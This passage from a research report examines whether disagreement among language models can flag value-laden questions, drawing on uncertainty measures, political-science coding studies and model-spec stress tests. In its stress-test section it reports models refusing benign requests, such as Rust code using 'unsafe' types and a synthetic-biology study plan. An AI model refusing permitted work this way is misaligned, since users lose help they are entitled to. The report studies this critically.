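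Mutual information can't separate disagreement about facts from disagreement about values, even when the questions have the same form. Suppose one model assigns probability 1 to the claim that the United States entered the Second World War in 1941, and another assigns it probability 0. The mutual information is 1 bit, and it would be the same if the two models assigned those probabilities to the claim that euthanasia should be legal. The formula uses only the probabilities, which are identical in both cases, so no threshold can separate the two questions. A bigger panel or more careful sampling would measure the probabilities better, but would not add any information about why the models differ.

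Houlsby and colleagues applied the measure to preferences as well as to ordinary classification. In the preference version, the learner predicts which of two items a person prefers and uses the measure to choose the next pair to ask about. The answers express that person's tastes, but the learner is still predicting a fact the person can supply, namely what they prefer.

According to *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022), epistemic uncertainty is called reducible because it would fall if the model learned the correct label for the example. An archive could supply the label for the railway station question, but the label for the euthanasia question would have to come from whoever writes the training data. Models trained on that label would then agree with that person, without anyone having learned anything about euthanasia.

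### Errors that a model repeats

Disagreement between models cannot be measured with only one model. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the mutual information is then zero by construction, so the calculation attributes all the remaining uncertainty to chance, even when the model lacks relevant knowledge. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time looks entirely reliable by this measure.

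Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested whether other models can expose such errors. Chatbots answer in sentences, and their developers often do not publish the probabilities behind them, so the method works from the text alone. A separate program scores how similar two answers are in meaning, with 1 for the same meaning. The researchers sample several answers from the model they want to check, called the reference model, and several from the other models. They then calculate three quantities:

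- within-model uncertainty = 1 − the average similarity among the reference model's own answers
- total uncertainty = 1 − the average similarity between the reference model's answers and the other models' answers
- cross-model uncertainty = total uncertainty − within-model uncertainty

The paper calls the first of these aleatoric and the last epistemic.

If similarity is 1 for matching answers and 0 for different ones, a reference model that always answers 1942 has a within-model uncertainty of 0. If four other models always answer 1941, the total and cross-model uncertainty are both 1. For five exact copies of a model that each answer yes half the time, the total and within-model uncertainty are both 0.5, so the cross-model uncertainty is 0. Subtracting within-model uncertainty from the total removes the disagreement that comes from random sampling, which the simple pairwise count includes.

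The result describes the reference model and may change when a different model is the reference. If one model answers yes half the time and no half the time, while four others always answer yes, the first model gets a cross-model uncertainty of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, but each of the others gets 0.125. An overseer who wants a single score for the question would have to use each model as the reference in turn and average the results.

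Hamidieh and colleagues used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each: Google's Gemma 2, IBM's Granite 3.0, Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Mistral 7B. All are small compared with the leading commercial systems. Seven of the ten tasks were question answering, and the other three were school mathematics, translation from German and summaries of news articles. A larger Llama model marked the answers against reference answers. The researchers checked 100 of its marks by hand and disagreed with fewer than six per cent.

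Among the 5 per cent of answers with the lowest within-model uncertainty, wrong answers had clearly higher cross-model uncertainty than right ones. The difference faded as within-model uncertainty rose. Some earlier systems consulted a second model only when the first was uncertain, so they skipped the confident answers, where a second model helps most.

Adding the two uncertainties also detected errors better, on average, than within-model uncertainty alone on all ten tasks. The AUROC, the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one, rose by 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. More samples from one model did not have the same effect. On TriviaQA's trivia questions, twenty answers from Mistral's model gave an AUROC of 0.76, while one answer from each of the five models gave 0.87. In a test of two larger commercial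 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Cross-model uncertainty was much less useful on its own. Its AUROC, averaged over the five reference models, was between 0.52 and 0.55 on six of the ten tasks, barely better than guessing. It reached 0.77 on CoQA, where the models answered questions about a passage and were right more than 90 per cent of the time.

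The researchers attribute this to the number of good answers a task allows. Cross-model uncertainty works best when a task has one correct answer that all the models phrase similarly, while their wrong answers differ from one another. It works badly for news summaries because two good summaries of the same article can differ greatly. Across the datasets, the AUROC of cross-model uncertainty rose with the overlap between the questions that different models got right (a correlation of 0.72). It fell by as much where the models succeeded on different questions, because a correct model then often disagrees with incorrect ones.

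Hamidieh and colleagues warn that disagreement may not mean uncertainty when a question has several distinct correct answers. An overseer would face this problem with plain factual questions too. If five models are asked to name a prime number greater than 100 and answer 101, 103, 107, 109 and 113, every pair disagrees even though all five are right. Hamidieh and colleagues also warn that models with similar training data or designs can make correlated errors, in which case their disagreement understates how uncertain the answer is.

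### One model reads another's answer

Gorbett and Jana measure disagreement by having one model, the generator, answer a question and a second, the verifier, process the question and answer together. They record the probability the verifier gives to each token of the answer, so the verifier doesn't have to generate an answer of its own.

*Cross-model perplexity* measures how unlikely the answer is according to the verifier. It is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the verifier gives the answer's tokens. If an answer has two tokens and the verifier gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the geometric mean is 0.1 and the perplexity is 10. If the verifier gives every token a probability of 1, the perplexity is 1. *Cross-model entropy* is the average entropy of the verifier's next-token probabilities across all positions in the answer. It measures how spread out those probabilities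 are, whichever token the generator produced.

The experiments used seven models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters. In some pairs the verifier was much larger than the generator, and in others they were about the same size but came from different developers. The table shows the mean AUROC for detecting the generator's errors, with the entropy of the generator's own predictions as the baseline.

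| Benchmark | Generator's own entropy | Cross-model perplexity | Cross-model entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 0.595 | 0.727 | 0.625 |
| TriviaQA, with a text to consult | 0.732 | 0.656 | 0.743 |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 0.779 | 0.750 | 0.738 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.584 | 0.623 | 0.621 |

On MMLU, cross-model perplexity beat the generator's own entropy in 12 of 15 generator-verifier pairs. The verifier did not need to be much stronger than the generator. In the best pair, OLMo was the generator and Qwen the verifier, both with about 7 billion parameters, and cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.50 for OLMo's own entropy. Gorbett and Jana conclude that differences in training matter more than differences in ability on this kind of question.

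The advantage shrinks or disappears on TriviaQA. When Mistral generated the answers and Qwen verified them, with a text to consult, cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, compared with 0.85 for Mistral's own entropy. The two models had almost the same accuracy, and the researchers suggest that they had similar gaps in knowledge. A verifier that lacks the same fact as the generator has no basis for giving the wrong answer a low probability.

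Gorbett and Jana also tested the simplest comparison, in which both models answer and a program checks whether the answers match. In pairs where the verifier was more than five percentage points more accurate than the other model, this gave a mean AUROC of 0.76 on MMLU, 0.78 and 0.79 on the two versions of TriviaQA, and 0.90 on GSM8K. It beat both of their own measures on every benchmark. Their measures take less compute, since the verifier doesn't have to generate anything, but an overseer with enough compute to have every model answer loses nothing by comparing the answers directly.

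These tests can only find errors, because they mark every answer right or wrong. MMLU's "moral scenarios" section, for example, asks whether a character's behaviour is clearly wrong by ordinary American standards. The answer key lists one correct option per question, so a model that chooses another option because of different values gets the same mark as a model that misread the story.

### How many factual questions would get a flag

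In both studies, disagreement is a sign that a model may have got a fact wrong. The proposal uses the same sign to identify value-laden questions. Disagreement can still be useful for this if factual disagreements are rare enough.

The accuracy of two models gives a rough estimate of how often they disagree. In Gorbett and Jana's experiments, OLMo got 56 per cent of the MMLU questions right and Qwen got 72 per cent. Two models that choose the same option are either both right or both wrong, so these two must choose different options on at least 16 per cent of the questions. Disagreement could be that low only if Qwen were right on every question that OLMo got right. If their errors were independent, exactly one of them would be right on 47 per cent of the questions, and they would also disagree on some of the questions that both got wrong.

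Better models disagree less on the same questions. If one model were right 97 per cent of the time and another 95 per cent, they would disagree on at least 2 per cent of questions. If their errors were independent, exactly one of them would be right on about 8 per cent.

When most questions are factual, a panel that splits on even a small percentage of them can produce many false alarms. In the earlier example of 900 factual and 100 value-laden questions, the panel splits on 70 of the value-laden ones, an invented figure. If it also splits on 8 per cent of the factual questions, it produces 72 false alarms, and about half of all flags are correct. At 47 per cent, it produces 423 false alarms, and only one flag in seven is correct.

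The first premise is most likely to hold for facts that are easy for every model on the panel, and least likely to hold for facts that only some of the models have learned or that require long reasoning, where any model may make a mistake. Overseers have particular reason to want help with these harder questions, and such questions will remain as models improve, because people tend to give harder questions to better models.

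### Answers that go out of date

Models can also disagree about a fact because their training text ends at different dates. A model has no access to later discoveries unless it can search the web or someone shows it a newer document.

The exponent of matrix multiplication is a recent example. Multiplying two large matrices, or grids of numbers, with *n* rows and *n* columns takes roughly *n* raised to this exponent in arithmetic steps. The exponent is 3 for the method that students learn. Decades of research had lowered it to about 2.37, and many experts thought the best possible value was 2. As Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026), OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, in October 2026, and outside researchers have since re-proved that it works. On 24 November OpenAI released an AI-generated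 proof that no method can do better, along with a formal version of the result for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

Suppose an overseer now asks three models for the exponent. The first, whose training text ends in the summer of 2026, answers that the value is unknown but lies between 2 and about 2.37. The second, whose text ends in early November, answers that it is at most 9/4. The third, whose text includes December, answers 9/4. Each model might give the same answer every time, so within-model variation would be low and cross-model disagreement high. One would expect the same pattern from models with firm and opposed values.

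A majority vote would not help if most of the panel is older, because the model that disagrees has the latest information. Agreement would not have been a good sign a few months earlier either. If someone had pressed a panel for a single number in the summer of 2026, the models might well have agreed on 2, the value many experts expected, and they would all have been wrong.

The question "What is the exponent of matrix multiplication?" has always had the same answer, because the exponent was 9/4 before anyone proved it. But the answer to "What is the lowest exponent that anyone has achieved?" changes with each discovery, so two models that answer it differently may each be right as of the date its training text ends. Putting a date in the question removes that ambiguity. To check whether training dates explain the rest of the disagreement, an overseer can give every model the new result and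 ask again.

### The dispute over epistemic uncertainty

This report has so far used "epistemic uncertainty" to mean what mutual information measures, but not all researchers use the term that way. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) collects several definitions, shows that they conflict, and calls for new ways of describing uncertainty in language models.

Their main example closely resembles the first row of the two-model table. A learner has ruled out all but two hypotheses, one that gives "yes" a probability of 1 and one that gives it a probability of 0. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement say it is at its maximum here. Others define it by how many hypotheses are still plausible, and say it is close to its minimum. By their definition, it would be greatest if every probability between 0 and 1 were equally plausible, although the mutual information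 would then be only 0.28 bits. Still others define it by how far the question lies from the training data, and couldn't measure it here without knowing what those data were.

The definition of aleatoric uncertainty is just as unsettled. A straight line fitted to data that follow a curve will make errors however much data there is. Some researchers count those errors as irreducible, which makes them aleatoric, while others reply that fitting a curve would reduce them. The boundary is even harder to draw for a chatbot, because it can ask the user a question, and the answer may clear up a request that seemed hopelessly unclear.

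Kirchhof and colleagues also doubt that epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can be separated in practice. They cite experiments by Bálint Mucsányi and others in which estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, where 1 would mean that both ranked the examples identically. The epistemic estimates predicted disagreement among human annotators about as well as the aleatoric ones did. This is mildly encouraging for the proposal, because it means that disagreement between models can carry information about disagreement between people. But annotators can disagree because an example is hard to make out, even when their values don't differ.

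*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) found a cleaner separation with a system built for the purpose. Variation between its ensemble members tracked the system's errors. A separate component, which learned to estimate ambiguity, tracked disagreement among annotators, with a correlation of 0.74 to 0.79 on one dataset, compared with 0.36 for the best competing method. If that result carries over to language models, the component that predicts human disagreement well would be separate from the one that measures disagreement between models.

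Other researchers have responded by adding categories. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity in the user's input, gaps in the model's knowledge and randomness in how the software picks tokens. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) uses four different models and separates uncertainty about what the question means from the usual two kinds. Neither scheme has a category for differences in values, so if models confidently disagreed about euthanasia, their disagreement would have to go under an existing category, most likely as a gap in knowledge.

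Mutual information still has defenders. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) accepts that the two kinds of uncertainty often cannot be cleanly separated, but uses the measure because it has a sound theoretical basis and has worked in practice, for instance in detecting misclassified examples. Kirchhof and colleagues would also keep the terms, but advise anyone who uses them to state exactly what they mean and what the estimate is for. An overseer who follows that advice would have to say that the estimate is for finding value-laden questions, and its success at finding errors is not evidence that it can find those questions.

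The theory gives a reason to expect little disagreement between models on value-laden questions, which is the opposite of what the proposal needs. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) treats epistemic uncertainty as the part of a model's prediction error that better training could remove, and aleatoric uncertainty as the part that would remain. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and people have written both for and against euthanasia, so a model that predicted such text perfectly would give some probability to each answer. Two perfect models of the same text would give the same probabilities. The mutual information would then be 0, and the dispute would appear only as variation within each model. The panel would split on euthanasia only if something pushed its members towards different answers. Differences in the pretraining text could do that, as could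 post-training if developers train their models towards different positions.

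## Disagreement that follows ambiguity and conflicting principles

Premise 2 of the argument is that competent models disagree when the answer depends on values or on contested premises. The best evidence for it comes from two large experiments, one on applying definitions in political science and the other on requests in which two values conflict.

### Fourteen coding tasks

Political scientists often sort thousands of texts into categories, which they call coding. They write a *codebook* that defines each category and gives rules for applying it, and then people or models use it to code the texts. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Kentaro Nakamura, Jing Ling Tan and George Yean repeated one coding task from each of 14 published studies. Every task was to answer a yes-or-no question about each of 100 texts, such as whether a condition attached to a World Bank loan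 concerned fiscal policy, or whether a speech at the United Nations treated climate change as a security threat.

Thirteen models from six developers answered the questions, ranging from Mistral 7B (May 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026). The three authors, all doctoral students in political science, coded the same texts without discussing them. Most of the original researchers had not released their codebooks, so the authors wrote new ones from the published articles, using drafts produced by GPT-5.5.

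Agreement among the three human coders varied widely by task. Any two of them gave the same answer 99 per cent of the time when judging whether a campaign message attacked the opponent, but only 53 per cent of the time when judging whether a parliamentary speech used emotive rhetoric, which is hardly better than tossing coins. The paper corrects for chance agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Seven of the 14 studies had an alpha above 0.4, and the paper analyses these separately from the other seven.

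They measured disagreement among the models with *Gini impurity*. If *p* is the share of models that answer yes,

Gini impurity = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

Suppose ten of the 13 models answer yes and three answer no. Then *p* is 10/13, and the Gini impurity is 2 × 10/13 × 3/13, or about 0.36. This is the chance that two random draws from the panel give different answers, if the same model can be drawn twice. The simple pairwise count excludes such repeats, so it is slightly higher, at 30 of 78 pairs, or about 0.38. Gini impurity is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly.

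| | Mean Gini impurity where the three human coders agreed | Mean Gini impurity where they split |
|---|---|---|
| Seven studies with more reliable human coding | 0.075 | 0.250 |
| Seven studies with less reliable human coding | 0.085 | 0.239 |

One dissenter among 13 models gives a disagreement score of 0.14, and two give 0.26. On average, the models disagreed about as much as a panel with two dissenters on texts that divided the human coders, and about half as much as a panel with one dissenter on the other texts.

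This is a strong association, but the human coders agreed on most texts. In the more reliable studies, they were unanimous on 565 texts and split on 135. Multiplying these counts by the averages in the table shows that about 56 per cent of the model disagreement in those studies fell on texts where the coders were unanimous. Some of those texts may still have been ambiguous, since three coders choosing at random between two labels would all agree a quarter of the time. On others, some of the models were probably wrong.

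To test whether the texts were hard only for people without specialist knowledge, Nakamura, Tan and Yean recruited five experts on the subjects of two of the studies. The experts coded the ten texts in each study that divided the models least and the ten that divided them most. They agreed with one another 93 per cent of the time on the first set and 60 per cent on the second. The three authors agreed with one another at the same rates, so expertise did not resolve the difficult cases.

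In addition, 165 crowd workers in the United States each coded 20 texts from one task. Across the 14 studies, the average Gini impurity among these workers was 0.24 on texts where the models mostly agreed and 0.38 on texts where the models did not. The workers agreed less with the three authors than the models did, but they disagreed among themselves on much the same texts as the models.

The pattern also held in a further study, on nostalgia in party manifestos, where the authors used the original researchers' detailed instructions instead of their own codebook. The models' average Gini impurity was 0.16 where the four original coders agreed and 0.30 where they split. In a study that sorted sentences into economic policy, social policy or neither, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

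The disputed texts suggest that the models disagreed because it was unclear where a category ended. A speaker from the Maldives told the United Nations that environmental damage was threatening "the very survival of our people", which could count as treating climate change as a *security* threat or only as a terrible danger. A British minister thanked a colleague for running an effective campaign, which could count as emotive rhetoric or as ordinary parliamentary courtesy. The wording of both statements is clear. General features of the texts, such as their length, rare words and negations, did not reliably predict disagreement among the models.

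### Rewriting the rule

So far this is only a correlation. To test whether an unclear rule causes disagreement, Nakamura, Tan and Yean rewrote one codebook and repeated the task. The codebook came from a study of the advice American officials gave during Cold War crises, and coders had to decide whether a text was mainly about an adversary's politics or about military matters. With the new codebook, alpha among the three human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the humans, and several reached an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64. Two of the weakest models, Mistral 7B and the smaller version of Qwen2.5, did worse, perhaps because they had more trouble following the longer instructions.

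The texts, people and models were the same both times, so their fixed features can't explain the change. If the coders had disagreed because they knew different facts about the Cold War or favoured different foreign policies, a better definition of "political content" should have made little difference. The experiment is a simple conditioning test, in which the researchers asked the same question again with one element, the definition, held fixed.

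The three authors had already coded these texts once, and one of them wrote the new codebook, so practice or memory may have helped them agree. The crowd workers provide a cleaner comparison because the authors assigned them to codebooks at random. Ten workers used the old codebook and 12 used the new one on the same 20 texts. Gini impurity was 0.42 with the old codebook and 0.29 with the new one, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. The workers' agreement with the three authors rose only from 60 to 66 per cent, which could be due to chance.

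It is less clear which change to the codebook mattered. The paper describes the new version as having clearer definitions and more explicit rules, but the two versions printed in its appendix differ mainly in four example texts, two military and two political. The examples may account for most of the effect. This result also comes from only one of the 14 tasks.

Higher agreement does not always mean better answers. If a codebook told everyone to answer no whenever they were unsure, coders would agree more often without understanding the texts any better. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, in which six models coded tutoring transcripts, illustrates a related problem. A model that revised the codebook using only the disputed cases could identify where a boundary was unclear, but not which side of it the experts would choose.

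### Where definitions involve values

These experiments are mainly about contested definitions, according to the working test for value-laden questions. Once a codebook defines fiscal policy, a supporter and an opponent of higher taxes should agree on whether a loan condition falls under it. This applies even to more political categories such as "Western dysfunction", where coders had to decide whether a text claims that Western democracies are failing, not whether the claim is true or whether they welcome it.

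The definition can still be a matter of values. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, study people and models that label chatbot answers as safe or unsafe. They separate three causes of disagreement: misunderstanding of the task, unclear policy, and different views about what is harmful. But they warn that the last two are often hard to tell apart. Their example is a rule that answers should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Making that rule precise requires deciding whose understanding of freedom and equality to use.

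This limits what a rewritten codebook can achieve. Few people mind exactly where a political scientist draws the line between political and military advice, so the researcher can choose. When a company defines "harmful", it may get its annotators to agree by taking one side of a dispute about values.

Some disagreement remains even after careful attempts to clarify the rules. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) tested its guidelines on about 50 samples and fixed the gaps found. Five people then labelled each of the remaining samples, and they still disagreed about some borderline cases. All five chose different labels on only about 1 per cent of the samples, and the paper concludes that unclear guidelines were not the main cause of the remaining disagreement. This is suggestive, but a guideline that leaves the boundary between two labels unclear can split people between those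 two labels without leading all five to choose different ones.

### Requests that set two values against each other

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* deals with values more directly. Jifan Zhang and colleagues began with 3,307 values that earlier researchers had identified in Claude's conversations with users, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty". They drew 150,000 random pairs and had three models write requests in which an assistant could not fully satisfy both values. They also produced versions in which the user leans towards one of the two values. Removing near-duplicates left more than 300,000 scenarios.

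In one scenario, an internet company serves both wealthy cities and poor rural areas, and the user asks whether it should charge poorer customers less. The values in conflict are social equity and business effectiveness. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for the lower prices, while GPT-4.1 stressed the company's need to make a profit.

Twelve models responded to every scenario: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. To compare long written answers, the researchers turned each one into two numbers. For each value, Claude Opus 4 first described a range of possible responses, from 0 for strongly opposing the value to 6 for strongly favouring it. It then matched each model's answer to the closest description. The disagreement score is

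disagreement = the larger of (standard deviation of the scores for value 1, standard deviation of the scores for value 2).

The *standard deviation* measures how far scores typically lie from their average. Suppose six models score 5 on social equity and the other six score 1. The average is 3 and every model is 2 points away from it, so the standard deviation is 2. If the standard deviation for business effectiveness is 1.2, the scenario's disagreement score is 2, the larger of the two. The researchers counted a score of 1.5 or more as high. A score that high requires at least two models to differ by 3 points or more, the distance from neutral to strongly in favour.

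At least one pair of models differed significantly in more than 220,000 of the 300,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000. This supports premise 2 as a tendency, because models often respond differently when values conflict. But 70,000 is less than a quarter of the scenarios, and the researchers had designed them to be divisive. A flag that required broad disagreement would have missed most of these value conflicts.

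Some of the disagreements had causes other than values. One user asked for Rust code with "unsafe" types, which are a standard feature of the programming language and have nothing to do with hacking. Some of the larger models refused on safety grounds, while smaller ones helped. Those refusals look like a mistake about a technical term. In another case, Claude Opus 4 refused to provide a study plan for synthetic biology and Claude Sonnet 4 provided one. Zhang and colleagues attribute differences of this kind mainly to an extra safety filter that Anthropic had placed on Opus. An overseer who saw only the disagreement scores could not have distinguished these cases from the dispute over internet prices.

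### When every answer breaks the rules

A developer's specification, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec*, works much like a codebook. If it gave clear guidance on a request, models trained on it should respond similarly. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked whether disagreement among OpenAI's models reveals faults in the document.

Three models, Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the specification and judged the answers of five OpenAI models. An answer failed if at least two of the three judges called it non-compliant or could not tell. The researchers were most interested in scenarios where all five answers failed. If five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that satisfies the specification. For example, a user may ask for risky information that also has legitimate uses in research. Helping may violate a safety rule, while refusing may violate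 the instruction to assume the user means well.

| Scenarios | Share in which all five OpenAI models failed |
|---|---|
| Random sample of all scenarios | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 5.1% |
| Lowest range of disagreement among the OpenAI models | 0.7% |
| Highest range of disagreement among the OpenAI models | 9.7% |

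The increase is 3.3 times, 4.6 times or more than 13 times, depending on the comparison. Dividing 3.6 and 5.1 per cent by the 1.1 per cent for random scenarios gives 3.3 and 4.6. Comparing the two extremes, 9.7 and 0.7 per cent, gives the largest figure. The first two ratios are smaller because the random sample already contains some scenarios with high disagreement, and the 5.1 per cent covers everything above the threshold, including cases only just above it. For an overseer who wants to know how much a flag improves on random selection, the relevant figure is 4.6. But at least one model gave an acceptable answer in about 95 per cent of the flagged scenarios.

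These percentages also depend on judges who often disagreed about the rules. Claude Sonnet 4 failed 48 per cent of the answers, compared with about 36 per cent for each of the other two. Their agreement, measured by *Fleiss' kappa*, was 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance would produce. One answer gave a parent the home-school science curriculum they had asked for, without evolution or climate change. o3 accepted it because nothing in the curriculum was false, but Claude failed it for leaving out well-established science. If one judge's objection is enough to fail an answer, the share of high-disagreement scenarios in which all five models failed rises from 9.7 to 49.4 per cent.

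Models could agree even when the rules were unclear. When a user asked for an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, all the OpenAI models refused. Zhang and colleagues argue that the refusals follow the specification's requirement of factual accuracy but break its rule that models should present views from across the spectrum of opinion. Because the models all resolved this conflict in the same way, it did not show up in their disagreement score.

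Unlike the codebook experiment, this one included no rewriting, so it did not test whether models retrained on a changed specification would agree. Zhang and colleagues accept that differences in training data and methods may also have contributed to the disagreement. They add that models wrote all the scenarios, the list of values came from Claude's conversations, and Claude models did most of the scoring, any of which could have skewed the results.

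For the proposal, the main limitation is that every scenario involved a value conflict. Without factual questions for comparison, the experiment can show which conflicts divide models most, but not whether disagreement separates value conflicts from factual questions. The political-science tasks only partly fill this gap. They included many easy texts on which both people and models agreed, but nothing like the question about the railway station, which is the kind most likely to cause false alarms.

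### Asking one model again

Controversial questions might also make a single model's answers vary. Moore and colleagues tested this in 2024 with about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. They measured how much a model's probabilities of supporting and opposing a position changed when they reworded a question, and when they asked related questions on the same topic. Their measure of inconsistency is 0 if the probabilities never change and about 0.46 if the model flips completely between two answers.

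The chat version of Meta's Llama 3 had an inconsistency score of about 0.4, close to the maximum, on related questions about euthanasia, and a score of 0 on women's rights. Overall, it was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones. For GPT-4o the gap was only about 17 per cent. GPT-4 chose which topics counted as controversial, though human raters broadly agreed with its choices.

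The version of Llama 3 without post-training had much more even scores, about 0.2 for euthanasia and 0.1 for women's rights. This does not mean that it had a firmer view, because the measure compares probabilities. A model that gave each side 50 per cent every time would score 0, even though its sampled answers would vary as much as possible. Post-training may push a model to commit to one answer, which makes it possible for the model to switch to the other.

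Nobody appears to have repeated this comparison with current models, but later studies address parts of it. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) collected ten long answers to each question from a model and compared the values they favoured. The models were more consistent on everyday moral dilemmas than on public issues such as crime and politics, which fits the idea that political controversy increases variation. Post-training also made the models more consistent, whereas Moore and colleagues, using a different measure, mostly found the opposite.

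Nakamura, Tan and Yean had seven open models code every text in the political-science tasks ten times, with mixed results. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B changed its answer at least once on 41 per cent of the texts that divided the human coders, compared with 11 per cent of the others. A Llama model and the larger Qwen model showed a similar pattern, but the other four showed no reliable difference. Two of those four, Google's Gemma models, hardly ever changed their answers, even on texts that divided the human coders.

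Some newer models answer very consistently even when values conflict. *VALCON* (2026) compared two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next on a test of value consistency. The version that reasons before it answers scored 98.9 per cent, and the one that answers directly scored 71.0 per cent, although the versions may differ in other ways. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gave three leading models medical cases in which values conflict. The models changed about 3 per cent of their decisions when researchers reran the same cases, and fewer than 9 per cent on average when they reworded the parts about values. But *VAL-Bench* (2025), which tests whether models keep the same position when a prompt frames a controversial issue in opposite ways, found large differences in how consistent leading models are.

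Factual questions can produce more variation than that. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded test questions that have a correct answer, and found that a model gave at least two different answers to 15 to 30 per cent of them on average. The medical study used different models and tests, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they give no reason to treat an unstable answer as a sign that a question is value-laden. If each model on a panel answers a value-laden question consistently, random variation will explain little of any disagreement between them. Whether they disagree will then depend on how far they share the same values.

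## How far models share values

If models share most of their values, a panel will agree on questions that divide people, and the overseer will get no flag. Premise 2 is that models diverge on such questions, and they often did in Zhang and colleagues' stress test. But several studies of everyday dilemmas and political issues found that models agree with one another more than people do. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) suggests overlapping training data and similar training methods as likely causes.

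### Ten values and 3,000 dilemmas

For *Knowing But Not Doing* (January 2026), Huang, Qin and colleagues collected 3,000 Reddit posts in which people wanted advice about work, money, education, relationships or everyday ethics. For each post, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 wrote possible actions to match ten basic values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, tradition, power and benevolence. The researchers arranged the actions into five questions per post, each with four options. One post came from a separated parent who was upset that their three-year-old son's father was taking the boy to a new partner's house without discussing it first. In one question about this post, the options included insisting on a say in all such plans and proposing a meeting to go over what the two parents had agreed.

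Ten models released in 2024 and 2025 answered the questions, five from US companies (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Maverick) and five from Chinese ones (Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, Seed 1.6 and GLM-4.5). The researchers counted how often each model chose the action for each value, which gave every model a profile of ten numbers. They calculated the *Pearson correlation* between profiles, which is 1 if two profiles rise and fall exactly in step, 0 if there is no such pattern, and −1 if one rises exactly as the other falls. The correlation was between 0.99 and 1.00 for every pair of models, while for pairs of the 47 human participants, all American, it ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

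Two models can have matching profiles even if their answers differ. Suppose one model chooses benevolence over security in every odd-numbered question and security over benevolence in every even-numbered one, while a second model does the reverse. Each chooses each value half the time, so their profiles correlate perfectly, yet they never give the same answer. Real models surely agree more often than that, but a flag depends on whether models give the same answer to the same question, and Huang and colleagues report no figures for that.

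The options may also explain some of the similarity. If the benevolent action is usually better advice than the power-seeking one, most sensible advisers will choose it more often, whatever their deeper values. Consistent with this, the average human profile correlated at 0.99 with the average model profile.

The human range is also partly noise. Each participant answered about 107 questions, and any one value was an option in only about 43 of them. The researchers calculated an error of up to 15 percentage points in how often a person would choose a given value. For a model that answered all 15,000 questions, the same formula gives an error of about 1 point. Two people with identical values could therefore have noticeably different profiles, but two such models could not. Calculating each model's profile from 107 questions too would have made the comparison fairer.

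### Agreement on the same question

*Who Owns That?* (2026) comes closer to what an overseer needs, because it compares answers scenario by scenario. It describes 42 situations with debatable ownership. Models reached a single consensus in 28 of them and people in 18. People split into separate camps, each with a shared view, in 14 scenarios, and models did so in five. In one case, some people gave two partners nearly equal shares and others gave everything to the partner who had paid. The models agreed on an unequal split that neither camp had favoured, so a panel of models would not have flagged the case. The opposite also happened, with models forming separate groups where people agreed.

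In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), eight models, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.5, judged whether an argument would change their view. Each model's judgement differed from the human one in 41 to 46 per cent of cases, but the models agreed with one another considerably more than with people.

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, August 2026) compared reasons as well as verdicts. It used 500 short moral questions from an existing test called ETHICS, such as whether it is reasonable to expect a customer to advertise for you because you sold him a nice truck. Three people from a pool of five answered each question, as did three leading models of 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.815 among the models and 0.755 among the people.

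Pairs of models gave the same verdict 91 per cent of the time, and pairs of people 88 per cent. When three respondents answer a question with two options, either they all agree or two of the three pairs differ. The models must therefore have split on roughly 13 per cent of the questions and the people on roughly 18 per cent, a modest difference. A panel of these models would have failed to flag about 87 per cent of the questions, even though they were chosen for their moral content. Many of those misses would do little harm, because people mostly agreed on the answers too.

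The truck question is a more worrying miss. All three people thought the seller's expectation was reasonable, but all three leading models answered that it was not, so comparing the models with one another could not reveal the disagreement with people.

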